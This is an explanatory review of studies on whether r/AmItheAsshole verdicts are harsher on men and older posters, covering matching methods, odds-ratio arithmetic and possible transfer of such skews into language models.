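# Do moral verdicts from online forums pass gender and age bias into language models?

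## How a forum verdict is made and where a skew could enter

r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA for short, is a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were at fault. It had 24.5 million members in August 2026. Several studies agree that the strangers find men at fault more often than women, and older people more often than younger ones. They disagree about the reason. The disagreement matters outside the forum because developers train language models on text from Reddit, and people now bring those models the kind of question that AITA exists to answer.

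Reddit began to let users open their own forums in January 2008, and within two years they had founded forums for advice on relationships, money, health and the law. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) dates the first forums for judgment to a few years later. In June 2013 Marc Beaulac, a photographer, opened AITA to ask about an office dispute over the thermostat, after r/AskReddit, a forum for general questions, kept rejecting his question. Beaulac recalls in WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* that one person replied and thought he sounded right. Commenters on the forum are there to assign blame, and its rules still forbid requests for advice.

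### From story to verdict

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a typical thread. The poster (the person who tells the story and asks for a verdict) had married a few months earlier. She wanted to keep the marriage secret from her family on one of her rare visits home because they are racist and her husband is black. Her husband, the counter-party, expected her to tell them. Her title began with "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") because she had not yet done anything; posts about past conduct begin with "AITA". The moderators ban stories about violence, revenge or reproductive autonomy, so most posts that voters see concern families, partners, friends and work.

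Many posters state their age and gender in a compact marker, such as "I (26F)" for a 26-year-old woman. The marker is optional, and software has some trouble finding it. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, searched near first-person pronouns and could identify the poster's age and gender in 15.6% of posts. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, ran a similar search, had a language model read the same posts, and kept those on which the two agreed: 119,063 out of 456,200, or about 26%. Their search alone had misread "I'm 24" as a male aged 24. Figures on gender in the verdicts therefore describe only the minority of posters who chose to state it.

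Anyone may then comment. A comment that passes judgment carries one of five tags.

| Tag | Stands for | Who is at fault | Usual class in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | the poster | at fault |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | everyone involved | at fault |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | not the poster | not at fault |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | nobody | not at fault |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | undecided | dropped |

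A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot finds the comment with the highest score and attaches its tag to the post as a label, called the "flair". In the marriage thread, the top comment was tagged YTA, so the post got that flair. The commenter argued that it would be bad for her not to mention it if her husband expected her to and she was at all close to her family. Another commenter answered NTA and blamed the racist relatives.

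The winning commenter earns a point towards a joke rank ("Partassipant" for 1 point, "Galasstic Overlord" for 1,500), which gives regulars some reason to write what the crowd will endorse, and to write it fast. The top comment appeared after an average of 14.5 minutes, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, a set of figures from the moderators' bot for November 2022 to April 2023. Much of the eighteen hours is therefore spent ranking comments posted near the start. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, caution that Reddit votes are prone to path dependence, meaning that early votes influence later ones. In the bot's figures, NTA made up 72% of verdicts, YTA 16%, NAH 5%, ESH 4% and INFO 2%, so posters were judged at fault about one time in five.

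### What researchers count as the verdict

Nguyen and colleagues use the flair, or the highest-scoring comment if a post has no valid flair. Betti and colleagues add up the scores of all the comments under each tag and take the tag with the largest total. The two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose the top comment is tagged YTA and has 900 points, and the next three are tagged NTA and have 500, 400 and 300. The flair is YTA, but adding up the scores gives NTA by 1,200 to 900. The total draws on more voters and depends less on the luck of one well-phrased early comment. The flair's advantage is that it is the verdict visitors see.

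Other choices affect which posts or opinions count. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, keep only posts with at least 70% agreement on YTA or NTA. This gives clean labels but removes the close cases, where a slight preference for one gender would be most likely to change the verdict. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full spread of individual judgments. Botzer and colleagues and Hou and colleagues use individual comments, so posts with longer threads count for more. Nguyen and colleagues find that threads ending in YTA are longer, with 108 comments on average against 79 for NTA.

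Whatever they count, most studies then merge the tags into two classes (last column of the table) and drop INFO. Hou and colleagues also assign to these classes two rarer tags for conduct that has not happened yet. Merging simplifies the statistics but discards the voters' judgment of the other person. It puts a poster whom voters cleared because the other person behaved badly (NTA) in the same class as one whose quarrel was nobody's fault (NAH).

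### Association and direct effect

An association is a difference in how often two groups are judged at fault, before accounting for other differences in their stories. A direct effect is how much the verdict would change if only the stated gender or age changed and the story stayed the same. A hypothetical forum shows how much the two can differ. It has 100 posts by men and 100 by women, and only two kinds of story.

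| Found at fault | Broke a promise | Refused a favour | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 30 of 100 |
| Women | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

The usual measure of the association is the odds ratio. A man's odds of being judged at fault are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and a woman's are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Men are 1.5 times as likely as women to be judged at fault (30% against 20%), not 1.7 times, because the odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The direct effect of gender is zero, however, because voters on this forum blame 60% of people who break promises and 10% of people who refuse favours, whatever their gender. The whole gap arises because men tell more stories about broken promises.

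If the voters then become stricter with men who refuse a favour and blame 12 of the 60, the men's total rises to 36 and the odds ratio to 2.25. Part of that gap comes from the stories and part from the voters, but someone who saw only the totals, 36 against 20, could not tell how much came from each. Researchers studying the real forum start with the same problem. In the posts that Betti and colleagues collected, the odds ratio for men against women is 2.21. To measure the direct effect, researchers have to hold the story fixed, either by finding pairs of similar stories from men and women or by rewriting a story with the genders changed and asking for a second verdict.

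### Where a skew could enter

Voters may judge posters differently depending on gender and age, and there is some evidence of this in individual comments. Hou and colleagues examined 126,716 comments by people who had disclosed their age and gender in their own posts. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, after controlling for the gender and age of both and for the post's topic, length and score. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the other person in the dispute was of the other gender. Commenters were also about one point more likely to clear a poster for each 1.5-fold reduction in the ratio between their ages. These differences are modest, and they were measured in comments rather than final verdicts, which depend on anonymous upvotes.

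The kinds of stories people post may also differ by gender and age. Carson, a teenager in Sydney whom WHYY interviewed, posted after his parents gave his sister a car and him a phone case for Christmas. He admits that he never thought he was in the wrong and that he wanted reassurance. Within hours he had almost 700 comments, most of them outraged on his behalf. Forums get some stories like his and some from people who really doubt whether they acted well. If the proportions differ by gender or age, the verdicts will differ even if no voter reacts to a marker of either. Betti and colleagues suggest that men are more willing to share questionable conduct, while women more often post for support.

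The mix of people who vote can also skew the verdicts. A group with unusual standards can produce a lopsided record even if each member applies them evenly, for instance if young voters have little patience with grievances that mostly older people bring. When one group of voters outnumbers another, any preference for one's own group also puts the smaller group at a disadvantage. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the sample of Hou and colleagues, so about four in five comments on a woman's post came from her own gender, compared with one in five on a man's. With that mix, a 3.18-point preference for one's own gender would leave men roughly two points worse off, even if men and women shared it equally. The sample leaves out everyone who never disclosed a gender, so the true proportions may be different.

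### From the forum to the chatbot

People who want to know whether they were in the wrong can now ask a language model instead of a forum. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people put subjective personal questions to language models. It separated requests for help with thinking from oracle requests, which ask the model to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or finished message. One of its examples of an oracle request, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", could be the title of an AITA post. In two public collections of prompts, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle requests.

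Oracle questions have increased by some measures but not others. Fifty-two people in the United States donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that a given donor's personal question took the oracle form rose by a factor of 1.40 a year, and the number of such questions per person more than doubled annually. As a share of everything the donors typed, oracle questions stayed flat, partly because the donors asked for fewer ghost-written messages. WildChat, a public collection that ends in May 2024, also shows no significant change in the overall share. The donors already used chatbots for personal matters, and the types of question that grew among them were requests for decisions and for interpretations of other people, not verdicts on conduct. The evidence that people rely on models for moral judgment in particular is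 therefore weaker than the evidence that they ask more oracle questions.

Surveys also suggest that many people use AI for personal matters. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that British users increasingly turn to AI tools for personal and emotional advice, and according to Stanford (2026) almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of reaching out to other people. In a randomised trial with 2,302 participants, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow personal advice from AI.

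A chatbot is trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus from what precedes it, and training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction. If the corpus includes an AITA thread, the model has to predict the tag in a comment from the story above it. Any detail in the story that improves this prediction, including "(26F)", can leave a trace in the model. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using sample instructions and answers, ratings of its replies, and written principles. For example, Cheng and colleagues took 6,821 prompts that had received oracle-like replies, had a model write a less oracle-like reply to each, and used the pairs to train open models to prefer the new replies. Post-training on other material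 could weaken a gender pattern from pretraining, strengthen it, or introduce one that the base model never had.

### The positions

One view is that forum voters hold men and older posters to a stricter standard. Experiments with invented stories support this for men, but participants judged older people more mildly than younger people. Betti and colleagues disagree about gender, finding that men and women receive similar verdicts when their stories are similar, except in stories about friendship and relationships. A separate concern is that the verdicts record the opinions of a young, mostly female and mostly American group, whatever causes the gap between posters.

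Betti and colleagues expect that training on biased verdicts would reproduce the bias and might amplify it. Sharma and colleagues show that models do change some verdicts when only the genders change, mostly in women's favour, but forum verdicts may not be the cause. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) conjecture that such patterns reflect "distributional and alignment biases", meaning biases from the training text as a whole and from how the assistant was shaped afterwards. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gives that view some support. It found a gender asymmetry in eight of ten models, but the form of the asymmetry differed sharply between them. That would be surprising if all of them had simply absorbed it from one forum, but less so if their developers had used different amounts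 of the forum's text or had treated the models differently afterwards.

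## The view that the forum judges men and older posters more harshly

Two kinds of evidence support the view that Reddit's voters hold men to a stricter standard. Men receive worse verdicts than women in several large samples of posts from three forums, and laboratory experiments suggest why voters might be biased. The evidence on age is much weaker. Researchers tend to write that "male and older" posters fare worse, which makes the age finding seem better supported than it is.

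### Half a million posts and a classifier

The largest samples come from outside AITA. Botzer and colleagues studied how people judge one another on parts of Reddit where nobody writes YTA or NTA. They collected 1,260,818 tagged comments under 7,500 AITA posts from January 2017 to August 2019. They used these comments to train a classifier, a version of the language model BERT that Google released in 2018, to decide whether a comment found fault with the poster. It was right on 89% of the AITA comments it had not seen in training.

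They then applied the classifier to r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, two forums where people describe trouble with a partner, friend or relative and ask what to do. They ran it on the highest-scoring comment on each post and treated its output as the forum's judgment. The resulting figures are therefore based on a classifier's interpretation of advice, not on AITA verdicts. One advantage over AITA is that these forums' guidelines require posters to put their age and gender in the title, as in "I [M27]", so the sample is not limited to the minority who choose to mention them.

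| Forum | Posts by | Judged negatively | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationships | Men | 74,384 | 213,547 | 34.8% |
| r/relationships | Women | 78,823 | 295,013 | 26.7% |
| r/relationship_advice | Men | 26,281 | 79,697 | 33.0% |
| r/relationship_advice | Women | 20,714 | 77,840 | 26.6% |

On r/relationships, a man's odds of a negative judgment are 74,384 to 139,163, or 0.535, and a woman's are 78,823 to 216,190, or 0.365, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.47. The ratio for r/relationship_advice is 1.36, and taking the poster's age into account changes neither figure much. Botzer and colleagues describe these results as increases of 46% and 35% "in receiving a negative judgement", but the increases are in the odds. Men were 30% more likely than women to receive a negative judgment on r/relationships and 24% more likely on r/relationship_advice.

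They nevertheless call the association small, because phi, a correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, comes to only 0.09 on r/relationships and 0.07 on r/relationship_advice. Phi is 0 when men and women fare equally and 1 when every man is at fault and no woman is. It can be worked out from the two percentages:

φ = (p₁ − p₂) × √[ g(1 − g) / q(1 − q) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men and women at fault, g is the share of posts by men (0.42 on r/relationships), and q is the share of all posts at fault (0.30). The square root is 1.08, so phi is 0.081 × 1.08, or about 0.09.

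A low phi is compatible with an odds ratio of 1.47 because the odds ratio compares how two groups fare, while phi measures how well gender predicts a single verdict. Gender predicts it poorly because even among men, about two thirds were judged favourably, so the best guess for any poster is a favourable judgment. Squaring phi gives 0.008, which means that gender accounts for less than 1% of the variation in verdicts. The difference still adds up over many posts. If men on r/relationships had been judged at fault at the same rate as women, they would have received about 17,300 fewer negative judgments.

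The classifier also makes mistakes, and Botzer and colleagues write that they could not verify how well it works on other forums. Random mistakes would make a real gap look smaller but would not create one. On AITA, the classifier catches about 83% of the comments that find fault and wrongly flags about 8% of the others. At those rates, a true gap of 10.7 percentage points would appear as the 8.1 points in the table. Mistakes related to gender would be more serious. For example, "daughter" was among the ten words most typical of fault-finding comments on AITA. A classifier that had learned such associations could overcount criticism of parents on another forum merely because AITA's voters had been hard on parents.

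### Verdicts on AITA itself

In her 2021 master's thesis, *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online*, De Candia avoided this problem by using AITA's own tags. She collected posts from February 2014 to December 2019 and found an age and gender marker in about 8% of them. Her analysis covers 10,131 posts, 54% of them by women. For each post, she used the share of tagged comments that found fault with the poster rather than a single verdict. In her model, that share is 24% for women's posts and 32% for men's, an odds ratio of 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.58).

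YTA made up a larger share of the comments under men's posts than under women's, and NTA a smaller share. Among posts that had received any ESH or NAH comments, the shares of those tags did not differ significantly by gender.

*Social norms on Reddit*, a 2022 conference paper by De Candia and three co-authors, followed the thesis. One co-author, Gianmarco De Francisci Morales, later worked with Betti on a test of the rival explanation. Betti and colleagues found a larger odds ratio on the same forum, 2.21, probably partly because they counted verdicts while De Candia counted comments. When the tag with the largest total wins, a rise in the fault-finding share from 45% to 55% flips a post from "not at fault" to "at fault", so a moderate lean among commenters can produce a large difference in verdicts.

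*The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) studied a later year of AITA, from July 2020 to July 2021. It kept posts with at least 50 top-level comments, a majority that agreed with the flair, and a final verdict of either YTA or NTA. Voters blamed the poster in 38% of the 32,696 remaining posts. The share is only 18% among YTA and NTA verdicts in the moderators' figures, so the filters probably favoured posts where voters blamed the poster. Software could identify the gender of everyone involved in 13,935 posts.

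Xi and Singh report that men are 53% more likely to receive blame, and they call this number a log-odds ratio. A log-odds ratio of 0.53 would be an odds ratio of 1.70, while 53% higher odds would be an odds ratio of 1.53. Both are too small for their reported phi of 0.17, which requires an odds ratio of at least about 2. For a given odds ratio (OR), phi is at most (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1), which is 0.13 for an odds ratio of 1.70 and 0.11 for 1.53. Their chi-squared statistic also implies a slightly higher phi of 0.19.

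The plain reading of "53% more likely" does fit. If voters blamed roughly 31% of women and 47% of men, men would be about 1.5 times as likely to be blamed, and phi would be about 0.17. The direction of the gap is clear, but Xi and Singh print no table of counts, so readers cannot check these figures or be sure of the gap's size. The arithmetic would also change if they had entered each post twice, once for each party.

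They also conclude that men attract more blame both as posters and as counter-parties. In a dispute between a man and a woman, these are the same finding, because the sample contains only YTA and NTA verdicts and so exactly one side is at fault in each post. If voters blame 40% of the men who post about a woman and 30% of the women who post about a man, they must also blame 60% of the women in the men's posts and 70% of the men in the women's posts. The result for counter-parties therefore adds little independent evidence that the forum judges men more harshly.

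To compare more similar posts, Xi and Singh replaced the gendered words in each title with "someone", used a language model to turn the titles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and grouped similar ones. This produced 47 clusters containing 7,248 posts. In six of them, with 1,162 posts in total, phi for gender and blame was above 0.35, about twice its value in the whole sample. The themes of these clusters included family, intimate relationships, work, sports, money, medical treatment and judgments of appearance.

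The gap grew in these six clusters, where posts share a subject. This is some evidence for the view, because the gap should have shrunk if it arose only from men and women posting about different subjects. However, Xi and Singh chose the six because the association in them was strong, and they give no figures for the other 41. A title also leaves out most of what happened, so two posts about refusing to lend money to a sibling may differ in the detail that decides the verdict, such as an earlier promise to help.

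### Older posters

Botzer and colleagues estimate that each extra year of a poster's age raised the odds of a negative judgment by 0.59% on r/relationship_advice and by 0.34% on r/relationships. From age 20 to 50, the odds would rise by 19% on the first forum and 11% on the second. For a woman on r/relationship_advice, this would raise the chance of a negative judgment from 26% to 30%. Being male raised the odds as much as being 52 years older on that forum, and 112 years older on r/relationships.

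The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain even these small coefficients. But 90% of the posters were between 18 and 30, so the estimate for a 50-year-old depends mostly on differences among people in their twenties. Separate figures for people in their thirties, forties and fifties would show whether the trend continues, but Botzer and colleagues do not give them.

De Candia divided AITA posters into five age groups, the oldest running from 27 to 70. The share of YTA comments did not differ between the groups. The odds of an NTA comment were about 15% lower for the oldest group, which suggests harsher judgment, but that group also received a smaller share of ESH comments, which is in its favour. Her abstract nevertheless reports harsher judgment of certain age groups. That claim appears to come from separate tests that compared men with women inside each age group and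 found significant gaps at 21 to 23 and at 27 to 70. Those tests can show at what ages the gender gap is clearest, but not whether older people are judged more harshly than younger ones.

The same problem affects the age bands that Xi and Singh use.

| Poster's age | Posts | Phi | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–25 | 3,554 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 26–35 | 1,951 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 36–45 | 410 | 0.18 | Yes |
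| 46–55 | 136 | 0.15 | No |

They take this to mean that blame is associated with age between 15 and 45. But they ran a separate test within each band, where age varies little, so the tests most likely compared men with women again. If so, the gender gap is about the same size at every age, and the table doesn't show whether blame rises with age. The result for the oldest band isn't significant because the band has only 136 posts, so phi would have to reach about 0.17 to be significant. With 3,554 posts, 0.15 is easily enough. Of the 6,079 posts with a stated age from 15 to 65, only 28 came from people over 55.

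The "older" posters in these studies are mostly in their late twenties and thirties. The median age of posters in Betti and colleagues' data was 22. Claims about how AITA treats grandparents or parents of grown children rest on very few posts. Experiments with invented stories found leniency toward older people. If AITA's voters really are harsher, the reason may be that most of them are young.

### Why voters might be harder on men

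Most of these researchers cite the theory of moral typecasting, which holds that people tend to see a moral conflict as having an agent, who acts, and a patient, who suffers. People also find it hard to see the same person as both. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) states this as a trade-off in which a person's perceived vulnerability falls as their perceived intention rises, and vice versa. People direct blame at agents and often excuse victims even for harmful acts committed under duress. The theory does not mention gender, so it predicts a gender bias only if people more readily cast men as agents and women as patients.

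*Man up and take it* (Reynolds, Howard and colleagues, 2020) found that participants tended to assume that a person who had been harmed was a woman, especially when the text used the word "victim". Participants who watched animated shapes assumed that the shapes doing harm were male and the shapes being harmed were female. In a third study, participants saw an employee who complained of harassment as more of a victim if the employee was a woman. Reynolds and colleagues also found that people wanted harsher punishment for male perpetrators than for female ones.

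The studies of harassment and punishment are closer to AITA than the other two. Someone guessing a perpetrator's gender might sensibly say "male", since men commit more crime, without treating any particular man unfairly. AITA voters often know the poster's gender and are judging a particular act. Bias there would mean treating the same conduct differently depending on the poster's gender, as participants did when they wanted harsher punishment for men.

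Typecasting could hurt male posters even when they are the ones who suffered. *It's easier to blame men than to see men as victims* (Centre for Male Psychology, 2019), written by the researchers who reported the typecasting findings, suggests that people may overlook men's suffering or blame men for it. If so, a man who complained on AITA that his partner had humiliated him would have more trouble getting an NTA than a woman with the same complaint.

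The forum does seem to blame posters less when they come across as acted upon rather than acting. Xi and Singh measured how often the grammar of a post put the poster in each role. Each one-unit rise in the acting measure multiplied the odds of blame by 1.93, while each one-unit rise in the acted-upon measure multiplied them by 0.53. More words of sadness about the poster also went with much less blame. Botzer and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they read comments on the advice forums. Critical comments focused on what the poster had intended and done, while sympathetic comments treated the poster as vulnerable and expressed outrage at the other person.

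So voters care about who acted and who suffered. Typecasting also implies that voters need less evidence to see a man as the agent than to see a woman as one, but neither study tests this. If men describe themselves as acting more because they did more, voters could judge everyone's posts by the same cues and still blame men more often.

A second explanation is the "women are wonderful" effect. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic reported in 1994 that people rate women as a group more favourably than men, largely because they think of women as warm and kind. A voter with this attitude might give a woman the benefit of the doubt about her motives, but might also judge her more harshly for being unkind because they expected kindness from her.

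General goodwill towards women should help them in every sort of conflict, whereas typecasting should matter most when one person seems to have harmed another, and less when everyone or nobody is at fault. De Candia found a gap in YTA and NTA but not in ESH and NAH, which fits typecasting slightly better, although her analysis of each tag left out the posts that never received it.

PsyPost's *Feminine advantage in harm perception obscures male victimization* also reports that people regard indirect aggression by women, such as excluding someone socially, as less harmful. This is relevant to AITA because people post there about exclusion from weddings or holidays. The article adds that the greater concern for women diminishes for older women. If this concern caused the gap on AITA, the gap should narrow with age. It does not narrow in Xi and Singh's age bands, though they have too few posts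 above 45 for a good test.

Research on how people treat accusers does not always find a bias in favour of women. *Reject or Protect?* combines records of US government employees with five preregistered experiments on reports of workplace abuse. When there was little corroboration, third parties were less likely to act on a woman's report than on a man's. The difference disappeared or reversed when corroboration was strong, and corroboration mattered most when the person reporting had no established credibility. An AITA post is an uncorroborated account by an anonymous stranger, so this result suggests that voters would doubt women's stories more than men's. The comparison is imperfect because a manager who acts on a false report can ruin someone's career, while a voter who believes a false story loses nothing. Still, a bias that favours women in one setting may not carry over to another.

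Voters could also be harder on men without either stereotype, through the preference for one's own gender that Hou and colleagues measured.

The best argument for the view is that people in some experiments treat a man worse than a woman for the same conduct, and men also fare worse on three forums, as they would if people there had the same bias. People are unlikely to lose that bias when they use Reddit. A defender can therefore argue that we should expect gender to have some direct effect, and that anyone who attributes the whole gap to the stories has to show that the bias is absent.

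### Nobody assigned the genders

Only the experiments can isolate a direct effect of gender, which weakens this argument. None of the three forum studies showed voters the same story with the poster's gender randomly marked "M" or "F". Botzer and colleagues adjusted for age, De Candia adjusted for age group, and Xi and Singh grouped posts by title, but none of these steps holds constant what the poster did. Xi and Singh warn that unmeasured factors, including who the voters are, may explain their results, which they call "more suggestive than conclusive".

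Half a million posts make the estimate of the 8-point gap on r/relationships very precise, but they don't reveal its cause, and more posts wouldn't either. An ordinary difference between the stories men and women post could produce it. The even-handed voters in the hypothetical forum described earlier assign blame 60% of the time for broken promises and 10% of the time for refused favours. If half of the men's posts and a third of the women's were about broken promises, men would be at fault 35% of the time and women 27%, almost exactly as on r/relationships.

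## The view that the difference lies in the stories and not in the judges

Betti and colleagues tested whether the stories account for the gap. They paired men's posts on AITA with women's posts that told nearly the same story, compared the verdicts, and concluded that voters treat men and women alike except in stories about friendship and relationships. The study came out as a preprint in August 2024 and in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025. It appears to be the only study of the forum designed to separate the direct effect of gender from the effect of what men and women post.

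Researchers cannot randomly assign genders to Reddit posters, so Betti and colleagues looked for pairs of posts that happened to approximate such an experiment.

### Two routes from gender to verdict

They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. Gender and age affect the situations people get into, since only some people become pregnant and few teenagers quarrel at work. Gender, age and the situation affect whether someone posts about it. Voters respond to the story and to the gender and age stated in it. Gender can therefore affect the verdict both directly and through the story. Comparing men and women who tell the same story removes the indirect effect.

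This reasoning assumes that voters know only what is in the post, which is reasonable on an anonymous forum. It also assumes that every post gets the same kind of voters, as if Reddit drew them at random from everyone who uses AITA. Betti and colleagues had to make the second assumption because Reddit does not reveal who upvotes a comment.

The indirect route covers two possibilities. Men may behave worse than women in conflicts, or they may behave no worse but be more willing to write about it when they behave badly. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using forum posts, because the posts leave out the conflicts that people keep to themselves.

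### Finding the pairs

The data run from 2014 to 2020 and contain 250,770 posts with about 6.9 million tagged comments. After dropping posts without an age and gender marker and posts with very little voting, Betti and colleagues had 33,421 left. Women wrote 21,612 of these posts (65%). Voters found the poster at fault in 7,269 of the 33,421 (22%). These totals and the odds ratio of 2.21 imply that voters blamed about 31% of the men and 17% of the women, a gap of 14 percentage points.

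To match the stories, Betti and colleagues first measured how typical each one was of a man or a woman. They deleted the markers and trained BERT, the language model that Botzer and colleagues had also used, to predict the poster's gender from the remaining text. The predicted probability that the poster is a man is called the propensity score.

The first version of Betti and colleagues' model relied on the gender of a poster's spouse, as their preprint shows with a post about a funeral. The poster did not want to attend his father's funeral, but his wife thought he should. The model gave a 96% probability that the poster was a man. When the researchers changed only "wife" to "husband", the probability fell to 5%. The model had learned that people with wives are usually men, which is true but unrelated to whether men or women tend to have this kind of conflict. Relying on the spouse's gender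 would also have prevented the researchers from matching a man and a woman with identical stories, because the two would have received opposite scores.

They therefore trained a second version on text with the gendered words swapped half the time. This model gave the funeral story 26% with "wife" and 25% with "husband". A story about a pregnant woman whose mother wanted to see her bump on video stayed at 2% to 3% in both versions, as it should, because that situation really is typical of women. The choice of model made little difference to the final estimates.

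The next step was to measure how similar two stories were in content. Another language model, SBERT, turned each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, much as Xi and Singh had done with titles. The distance between post i and post j is

D = 1 − cos(i, j)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A man's post and a woman's post could form a pair only if they met four conditions:

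- The distance was below a maximum, which Betti and colleagues varied from 0.15 to 0.35.
- The propensity scores, converted to log-odds, differed by less than a set tolerance, known as the caliper.
- Both posts fell under the same topic. Software had sorted the posts into six topics by their vocabulary, plus "Other" for those that fitted none.
- The posters' ages were no more than five years apart.

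An algorithm then chose the pairs that made the total distance as small as possible, using each post at most once. The usual caliper is a fifth of the standard deviation of the log-odds. The formula printed in both versions of the study also divides by the number of posts, which would make the caliper far stricter. This may be a notation error, but if the software did the same, it would help explain why so few posts were matched.

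The procedure matched some stories well. For example, it paired a 17-year-old boy who refused to give his unemployed mother 50 złoty, when she already owed him 730, with an 18-year-old woman on the minimum wage who refused to lend her mother $100. But it also paired a 20-year-old woman in an argument over her sarcasm with a man who had cut off his best friend over a joke about his dead mother, and those stories have little in common beyond a broken friendship.

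### What the pairs show

To estimate the direct effect, Betti and colleagues averaged the difference in verdicts over all the pairs:

SATT = (1/N) × Σ [ Yᵢ(M) − Yᵢ(F) ]

The name stands for "sample average treatment effect on the treated", where the "treatment" is male gender. N is the number of pairs, and Y is 1 if voters found the poster at fault and 0 if not. A pair adds 1 to the sum if voters found only the man at fault, subtracts 1 if they found only the woman at fault, and adds nothing if both got the same verdict.

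With a maximum distance of 0.25, there were 699 pairs and the estimate was 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.10). Pairs in which only the man was at fault therefore outnumbered pairs in which only the woman was at fault by about 42. The odds ratio among these posts was 1.52, a statistically significant drop from 2.21 in the full data.

An odds ratio of 1.52 and a gap of six points imply that voters blamed roughly 21% of the matched men and 15% of the matched women. The women's figure is close to the 17% for all women, but the men's is well below the 31% for all men. Men whose stories resembled women's thus received much milder verdicts than other men. A simple penalty for being a man cannot explain this difference, since both groups are male. This is good evidence that the stories matter a great deal, but it does not show whether gender matters too.

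Betti and colleagues attribute the remaining six points to bad matches. Five people familiar with the data rated a random sample of 100 pairs on a scale from "very dissimilar" to "very similar", with three raters per pair. They applied a strict standard, counting two stories about shouting at a friend as dissimilar if one took place at home and the other in a restaurant. They rated 63% of the pairs as similar and 28% as dissimilar, with the rest in between. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

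| Posts compared | Number | Men minus women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 33,421 posts | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| All matched pairs | 699 pairs | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Pairs rated similar | 63 pairs | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| Other rated pairs | 37 pairs | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 |

(The first row follows from the odds ratio and the totals above. The other estimates are from Betti and colleagues.)

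Almost all of the gap is in the pairs that the raters did not consider similar. The counts are small. The gap of 0.03 in the 63 similar pairs is a net difference of two verdicts, and the gap of 0.30 in the other 37 is a net difference of eleven. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two estimates are so far apart.

The gap also varies by topic. It is close to zero in stories about family, but stories about friendship and relationships show a gap against men, which accounts for most of the six points. Betti and colleagues suggest that people apply gender roles more in this area. This is a large exception, because friendship and relationships is the most common topic in the data. Some other topics had too few pairs to provide much evidence either way, with only 29 about eating and cooking and 16 about being "on the move".

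The preprint and the journal article report the same main numbers, but the article claims somewhat less. The preprint states as fact that biased judges do not cause the apparent difference, whereas the article presents this as one interpretation. The article adds that Betti and colleagues did not preregister the study or account for the gender of the other people in the story. It omits the preprint's mention of earlier findings that older posters fare worse. It also omits a second breakdown of the similarity ratings, which rated 61% of pairs as similar and 25% as dissimilar and did not agree with the first.

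### Why men might post more doubtful stories

Betti and colleagues offer two reasons why men might post stories in which they look worse. The first is that men take more risks and have more confidence in their own judgment, as research on investors and players of war games has found. A man may therefore be more likely to get into a questionable situation, and more willing to tell strangers about it because he expects them to agree with him. The second is that women more often use online groups for support, and so may post mainly for reassurance. Regulars on AITA have long complained about such "validation posts".

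Neither reason is based on measurements of AITA posters, as Betti and colleagues acknowledge for overconfidence. The analogy with investing is also loose, because an investor can lose money, while someone who posts under a pseudonym risks little more than brief discomfort. Betti and colleagues also argue that pseudonyms make people on Reddit willing to share sensitive stories, which should reduce any difference caused by fear of exposure.

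They do have some evidence about agency, which raters scored on a five-point scale according to how much of the event the poster had caused or started. Posters whom voters found at fault scored 0.69 points higher than the others. Men scored about 0.52 points higher than women in the dissimilar pairs, but only 0.10 points higher in the similar pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

Compared with women in the similar pairs, women in the dissimilar pairs scored about a quarter of a point lower and men in the dissimilar pairs scored about a quarter of a point higher. One would expect this if women post more about things that happened to them and men post more about things they did.

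There is little sign that the raters inflated men's scores in the similar pairs, which weakens the objection that typecasting affected the raters too, leading them to score men higher for the same conduct. A more serious objection is that the 600 scores come from only 200 posts, and the analysis accounts for differences between raters but not for each post appearing three times. The result for the dissimilar pairs (p = 0.016) is therefore less secure than it looks.

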